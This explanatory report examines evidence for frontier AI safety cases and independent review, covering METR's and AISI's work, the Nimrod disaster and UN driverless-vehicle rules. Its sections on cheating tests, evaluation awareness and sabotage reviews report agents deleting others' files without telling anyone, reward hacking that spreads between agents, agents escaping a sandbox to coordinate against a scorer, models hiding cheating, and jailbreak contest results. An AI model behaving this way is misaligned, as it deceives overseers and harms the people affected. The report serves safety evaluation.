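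Results near the top of a test also depend more on how analysts process them. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less (METR, 2026).

METR has since added longer tasks. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer whose model's time horizon is a quarter of a danger threshold can expect a successor to reach the threshold in about seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time hardly depends on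 the method of analysis. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. For a 27-hour estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for inability arguments, which need the absolute figure, than for forecasters, who care mostly about the trend.

The time horizon also measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model completes a longer task in one try out of ten, it has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent tries.

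Harder tests take a lot of specialist time to build. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours, and the tasks might be too easy for models within a year. That leaves tasks that a computer can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer could still argue that a model can't do tasks like that, but the evidence would be the opinion of whoever graded the answers.

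### Human uplift studies

An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without an AI model. This is closer to the question in the risk model than testing the AI model alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off.

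Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Language models were already beating experts on written biology tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have expected a large difference. The models often gave people wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. With nine successes in all, the true ratio between the groups' success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A safety case could cite the trial as evidence that these models probably did not triple a novice's chance of success. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have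 an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%.

Two other weaknesses are harder to fix with money. Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and volunteers also stop when the study ends. The second weakness is delay. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work, and by then developers had released stronger models. Computer-based studies are easier to repeat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave written questions to 10 people without a science background, and coding and agent tasks to 47 people with a science background. But such a study can't measure whether someone has learned to keep cells alive.

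### Red-teaming of safeguards

Developers who argue that a model is safe because its safeguards are adequate usually rely on red-teaming, in which people try to break those safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that a failed attack counts as evidence only if there is a separate argument that the attackers were capable and had good reason to try. The developer should also state what the red team was not allowed to do, such as refining the same attack over many attempts.

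The security company Gray Swan runs public contests with cash prizes for breaking AI models' safeguards, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. If each message had an independent 0.3% chance of working, a thousand messages would have a 95% chance of breaking the safeguards of even the most resistant model.

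However, the attempts were far from independent. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, but only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but much of the difference is presumably skill. A safety case should therefore report how many hours the best attackers needed and whether their attack also worked on other dangerous requests. Red teaming cannot prove that a break does not exist, so the developer still needs a plan for when someone finds one.

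### Tests for cheating and deception

Behavioural tests support a claim that a model will behave well even when it could misbehave. Gray Swan tests AI agents in 25 scenarios where they can cheat. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
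| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

When scores differ this much between models, a deployer can't use evidence about one model to support claims about another. Smaller differences are weaker evidence because the scores are uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them, even by accident. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. The company pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private ones to developers.

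A rate of misbehaviour measured on one agent may not apply to a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A company that wants to deploy a team of agents therefore has to test them as a team, with the same access to one another's work that they will have in deployment.

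Something similar has happened outside such experiments. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a security test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

A model's answer about whether it cheated is poor evidence. When AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

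### Models that can tell they are being tested

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. To measure how well models can tell, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family.

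The experiment measures an ability, but a model may have that ability without using it. Models do show signs of considering, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use. The developer would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, but the rate in real use would be 10% if the model never suspected a test. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave badly on the grounds that nothing there has consequences.

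Developers can correct for a model's awareness of being tested by making tests more realistic. For instance, they can take a real conversation with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write it. Traces of the older model remain in the rest of the conversation, and Li and colleagues still found them after replacing the last nine messages. Developers can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives only a minimum for how often the model recognizes a test, since models that don't reason in writing make such remarks less than 1% of the time.

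The most direct correction is to look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it and run the test again. Several teams, including Anthropic's, have found that this changes safety-relevant behaviour. If misbehaviour rises from 2% to 6% with the pattern suppressed, the safety case should report both figures and rely on the higher one. Even 6% may be too low, because the intervention might remove only part of the model's awareness that it is being tested.

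### Interpretability

Suppressing a pattern is an example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability could provide evidence about why a model behaved well, which behavioural tests do not. So far it mostly supports narrower claims, such as that a particular internal signal is present or that changing it changes the output.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what models represent internally about being tested, what they write about it, and how much their behaviour changes when researchers alter the representation. These three measures did not change together. In the open Olmo models, the representation was present before any training as an assistant, grew stronger during the next stage and then stayed level, but the effect of altering it kept growing at every stage. A developer who tracked only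 the representation would have missed the later growth in its effect on behaviour.

AISI describes using interpretability in a safety case either to detect misaligned aims or to remove them. A detector needs evidence that it is accurate. One way to get this evidence is to have a red team train copies of the model with hidden aims and see how many the detector finds. If it finds 90 out of 100 and then finds nothing in the real model, that is encouraging. But a hidden aim that arose during ordinary training may look different inside the model from one that the red team planted.

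### Training as evidence

An argument from trustworthy behaviour needs a reason to expect the model to behave well beyond the tests, and the model's training might provide one. Anthropic's findings from 2026 include evidence both for and against this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a very different task from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. This is decent evidence that some good behaviour carries over to tasks unlike those in training.

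But training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their results on the test and not on separate audits. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Faisal reports that in other Anthropic research, from August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

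These results are compatible, since what carries over seems to depend on the training data. Two models with the same perfect test score can therefore deserve very different levels of trust. If one learned from ethical advice and the other from copies of the test, they can be told apart only by their training records. A developer who wants credit for training should therefore disclose the training data and keep some tests entirely separate from the people who choose it. Training can explain why a good result might hold in new situations, but someone still has to check a sample of them.

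### Formal proof

A formal proof establishes that a piece of code has a stated property for every input the proof covers, which no amount of testing can do. A computer can check each step of the proof. Formal proofs suit safeguards particularly well because an attacker who searches for an exception won't find one if the assumptions hold.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they run as a single thread and their inputs don't exceed a set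 size.

These proofs are about code and do not establish how a model behaves in the world. A language model is also a program, but nobody has defined "gives no dangerous help" mathematically, and AISI noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether formal methods could scale to frontier models. For now, a proof is most useful for the ordinary software around a model. In Srivastava's example of the refund agent, a company could prove that its server never approves a single payment above the limit, whatever request the model sends, so it would no longer need to trust the model to respect that limit. The proof would still hold if the agent split one large refund into five small ones, because it covers only the size of each payment.

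### What each kind of evidence can support

The evidence is worth little to a reviewer who can't examine it, but a reviewer may see evidence that the public doesn't. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust it on much of the reasoning. The last column of the table below lists what a reviewer needs to see, whether or not the developer publishes it.

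| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it cannot show | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model, with stated tools, fails at tasks that the harm requires | That a better-equipped user would fail too | The tasks, human baselines, full transcripts, and a record of the elicitation |
| Human uplift study | The model raises the success of a stated group by no more than a stated factor | What newer models or more determined people could achieve | The plan registered beforehand, results for each participant, and the model versions and settings |
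| Red-teaming | Attackers of stated skill did not break the safeguards with a stated effort | That no way through exists | Attack logs, the red team's skills, pay and restrictions, and a chance to attack the live system |
| Behavioural test | The model misbehaves at a stated rate in the tested scenarios | The rate in other settings, in teams, or when the model suspects no test | The scenarios, scoring rules and transcripts, plus results with test awareness suppressed |
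| Interpretability | A stated internal signal is present, or affects behaviour | That a model without the signal is safe | Access to the model's internal activity, and the detector's record on models with known flaws |
| Training | There is a reason to expect good behaviour in new situations | That the model will in fact behave well there | The training data and methods, and tests that the developer kept out of training |
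| Formal proof | Stated code has a stated property for all covered inputs | How the model behaves, or whether the property is the right one | The code, the exact property, the assumptions, and a proof that a computer can recheck |

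## Independent review and the ways safety cases fail

A reviewer can have access to all this evidence and still approve a bad safety case. That happened with the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, whose safety case had a large budget, experienced authors and an independent adviser.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explains that leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. For decades, the design had allowed fuel to reach hot pipes, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody.

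The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a ministry project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

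Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Those who wrote it widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave's review said that a duct rupture in another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

The people who wrote the safety case handed it over in a PowerPoint session, and the ministry signed it off. At the time, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that later destroyed XV230. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a part of the aircraft where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

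QinetiQ's job was to give independent advice, yet the ministry accepted the safety case in this state. The review found that BAE Systems bore "substantial responsibility" for the failure and that QinetiQ was partly responsible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An adviser who compared the list of hazards with the claim that the aircraft was safe should have noticed that two in five hazards had not been adequately addressed. The ministry later created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body.

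### Warning signs

Haddon-Cave found that people who wrote military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe. The Nimrod fleet's 30 years of flying were real evidence, but mostly about the aircraft when they were younger. By 2006, the fleet was ageing and flying more demanding missions, and the ministry kept postponing its retirement. AI developers can make the same mistake when they treat a good record with earlier models as proof that the next one is safe. A reviewer should be suspicious if all the evidence supports the same conclusion, or if the writer admits that a safeguard does not work as intended and then explains at length why this does not matter.

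Unclosed hazards are easier to spot, provided the reviewer looks beyond the summary. Haddon-Cave repeats Kelly's warning about safety cases that claim all hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log that is less clear-cut. The hospital with the triage software could truthfully report that all five of its claims had met their limits in testing, even if it had not resolved its doubt about nurses and the software missing the same patients. A reviewer should count the hazards and doubts still open at sign-off, then read a sample of the closed ones, because someone can mark a hazard closed by writing one confident sentence.

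A reviewer may also lack the time or independence to object. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who produced very long safety cases, partly to justify their invoices, and long safety cases take more time to review. Many auditors checked only for compliance with the procedure. At Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an auditor could have approved the Nimrod safety case because the required documents existed.

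### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the whole safety case, including passages the developer will remove from the public version. The reviewer can then tell the public whether the missing passages matter. METR did this for a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

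The reviewer also needs raw results, because a summary can hide how the developer scored them. Checking a sample is often enough. If a developer has mis-scored 5% of its test transcripts, a reviewer who reads 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The reviewer should choose the sample and be able to rerun the most important tests with the same tools and settings.

Independent review doesn't help if the tested system differs from the one in use. A developer can record a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the reviewer can compare it with the live model's fingerprint. The prompts, permissions and filters need the same check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The model in those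 chats may have been the one Anthropic had tested, but a safety argument that relied on the filters would not have covered the chats.

Staff can tell a reviewer what the documents leave out. The engineers at Kinloss, for example, could have explained how their aircraft were ageing. At an AI company, a reviewer should be able to choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. A reviewer who works inside the company can learn still more. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, but also reasons to think that current models would struggle to exploit them.

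Finally, the reviewer needs freedom to publish an unwelcome verdict and a fee that does not depend on the verdict. Even a fixed fee can create pressure if the reviewer hopes for another contract next year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its July 2026 version, excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company. One example it gives of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A team that earned half its income from them would not fit that description but could still lose much of that income.

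Under the same policy, Anthropic selects the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with powers to oversee the company. The chief executive and another senior officer approve the report before the reviewers see it, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. They may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic says it hopes to move this review ahead of the board's, but for now a reviewer may finish after the company has acted.

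### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument with two steps. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then argues from test results that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges the tests and also argues that a model could do severe harm without having both abilities.

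The reviewers worked mainly from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started. They did not have the company's hazard analysis, if it had one. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that they would not influence one another. The team then independently worked out possible routes to harm, searched every step of the argument for defeaters, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. The review took about four person-months.

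The most damaging objection concerned stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or case studies to support this, and they gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of the ordinary checks.

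CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its safety case is about a model with hidden aims. But such a model could presumably send out a faulty update too, and would only have to escape notice until the update was installed.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. It followed good practice by listing several doubts about its own argument, but it did not estimate the risk those doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Another objection, in one of the counter-cases, is that other industries never rely on product tests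 alone and also examine how the organisation works.

The review does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They also praised it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and this openness allowed them to find so many faults. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review reports no reply to the objections. With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analysis before spending months on the rest.

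### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much better access when it reviewed three Anthropic reports. The first two are about sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data. The third is about models that automate research and development (R&D).

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
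|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D in any field is very low |
| METR's access | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers and one staff interview | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | A private supplement on the evidence, the survey questions, and material from the March review |
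| METR's verdict | Agreed | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate |
| Response | Revisions and further answers cut METR's list from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 | Revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues | METR expected corrections that would remove 1 significant and 1 minor issue |

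METR used much the same method for each review. It rated the main claims on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. A "significant" issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain, while a "critical" one would make METR reject the report's main conclusion. None of the three published reviews lists a critical issue.

#### October 2025: an answer that changed

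While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about cheating or deception in its reasoning. People and software check that reasoning for bad intentions, and a model penalised for writing them down may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

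METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what its staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview before it published, and that employee's account broadly matched the company's. A single interview is weak evidence, but the arrangement is good because the employees had not seen the answers they were checking.

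METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims almost by instinct, without writing anything down. METR thought this was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

#### March 2026: agreement despite weak support

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to find misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. The model might have recognised the tests, and it had misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment did not catch. On one set of long software tasks, METR found that it cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

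Questions again revealed information that the report did not mention. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had problems with its method and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

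#### May 2026: a survey that could not show low risk

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore could not have shown that the probability was very low, because an employee who put it at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

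The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees were told in the survey that it was a main input for ruling the danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

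METR had two objections to the argument itself. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing explicitly that AI research would be automated first. Second, it considered only full automation, although progress could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering and experiments and people only chose the direction.

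METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested this and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical. It was right to judge the conclusion separately from the argument, because a safety case can be bad even if nothing goes wrong, as the Nimrod's would have been if the aircraft had not crashed.

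In March, too, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it could not have justified the decision.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews, but it didn't. METR's only change for confidentiality was to make one minor point in the March review less revealing. Because METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

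### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters and a more capable model, "Model 2", which it plans to use only internally.

No reviewer appears to have examined this report the way METR examined the earlier ones. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a report both covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits from its public version information readers need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review but had not done so, according to the commentator Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

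An external review would have been especially useful for Model 2. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on its record in public use, and a model used only inside the company has no such record. Outsiders also cannot test it unless Anthropic lets them.

Zvi was impressed by how much Anthropic disclosed but unconvinced by parts of the argument. Anthropic names eight routes by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Zvi replies that a company will have prepared for the dangers on its own list, so its success against those is little evidence that it can handle dangers it has not thought of. Zvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it failed to notice that agents in one of its tests had unintended access to the internet. In a review included in the report, Claude shared Zvi's concern that the company's test results may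 look better than they should because its staff know in advance what the tests will measure. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this review, but a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy behind these reports, the research organisation GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

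### Do safety cases work?

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. To counter this confirmation bias, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of the DeepMind case took this approach. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised the related objection that safety cases distort inquiry. A team assigned to argue for safety may choose tests that fit its argument and lose interest in questions that don't.

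One response is to change what authors are asked to do. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", and the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to state where they are not. Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports and promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk". But it still used a survey with wording that encouraged reassuring answers, so a new name is not enough. The people who design the tests also need to look for danger, and a developer can encourage this by assigning a separate team to build the strongest argument against release.

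A better reply is that developers will be biased whether or not they write a safety case, and writing one exposes the bias to criticism. METR could object to the survey because Anthropic had stated in writing that the survey was the main basis for its conclusion. This holds only if someone competent reads the document and is free to object. Otherwise, a safety case can make matters worse. Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

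There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha may have had other causes. Governments tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, and accidents would probably fall after an exceptionally bad year anyway. A fair test would compare similar sites with and without safety cases over the same period. That would be difficult for rare disasters, and harder for frontier AI because only a few companies build the systems.

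There is better evidence that writing and reviewing safety cases uncovers mistakes. Examples include the offshore operator that noticed its missing shutdown valves and Anthropic's discovery about its own training. Critics are right to ask what changed in the system after a review, because correcting a report, unlike fixing a valve, does not itself make the system safer. One modest result does concern the models themselves. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models.

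Haddon-Cave knew how badly a safety case could fail, but he still called the method "invaluable" when people use it properly. He wanted safety cases to be short and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

### A reviewer's checklist

This checklist draws on the DeepMind review, METR's methods and the failures of the Nimrod safety case. Its steps can be done in any order, except that reviewers should write down the routes to harm they can think of before they read the developer's, because it is hard to think of a missing hazard after reading a convincing list.

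| Question | What to ask for or do | Reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| What decision does the case support? | A written statement of its purpose, and the date of the decision | The system is already in use and nobody plans to reconsider |
| How could the system cause harm? | List the routes independently, then compare the list with the developer's | The developer has missed a plausible route |
| What was still open at sign-off? | The hazard log and the record of defeaters from that day | Serious items had no answer, and nobody had accepted the risk |
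| Could the evidence have counted against the system? | The original test questions, and answers from before any follow-up | Every possible result would have supported the claim |
| Do the results hold up? | A random sample of transcripts, and a rerun of the main tests | The scores change by more than chance would explain |
| Is the tested system the one in use? | Fingerprints of both models, current settings, and logs from the safeguards | Some users or staff bypass a safeguard |
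| What has the developer left out? | Signed answers about training and hidden capabilities, and private interviews with staff | Staff contradict the answers, or the people who run the system have never seen the case |
| What is the best argument against it? | Write a counter-case and send it to the developer | The developer cannot answer it |
| Does the conclusion need outside help? | List separately any evidence that is not in the case | The conclusion seems true, but the case does not establish it |
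| Is the reviewer free to object? | A contract with enough time, a fixed fee and no veto | The developer can block or delay an unwelcome verdict |

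## Laws that already require a safety case or something close to it

METR could tell the public that Anthropic's survey did not support its conclusion, but without a law giving it the power, it could not stop Anthropic from using the model. Under new international rules on self-driving vehicles, public authorities mainly judge the safety case and can refuse approval. England's rules on health software also require safety cases, but no regulator has to accept them before anyone uses the software. Most laws on frontier AI require developers only to publish how they manage risk, although the EU's code of practice goes further.

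### The UN rules on self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. The EU, China, Japan, the UK and the US were among those that endorsed them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two versions because countries admit new vehicles to their roads in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as those in the EU, where a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. These countries can adopt its text, in whole or in part, through their own procedures, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone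 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object. EU countries can already approve driverless vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use.

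The UN rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case arguing that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must state the conditions in which the system may drive, including the type of road, the speed limit and the weather, and show how it found and reduced the hazards. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a standing process for finding and reducing risks from design onwards. The rules require both the safety case and the management system because a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous car, and one safe car is little evidence that the next software update will be safe.

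The rules contain few pass/fail tests. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For example, the draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no tolerable crash rate.

The approval authority audits the management system, decides whether the simulations and test sites are credible, and assesses the safety case. It can demand demonstrations or further tests. After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical events, report regularly on wider trends, and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. The vehicle must also store data that investigators can retrieve after a crash.

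Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a weak assessment in one country can put unsafe vehicles on the roads of many. At the drafting group's meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only receive another country's approval. The UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This is sensible, since the granting authority does the assessment, but the receiving country may be unable to check the judgement it relies on.

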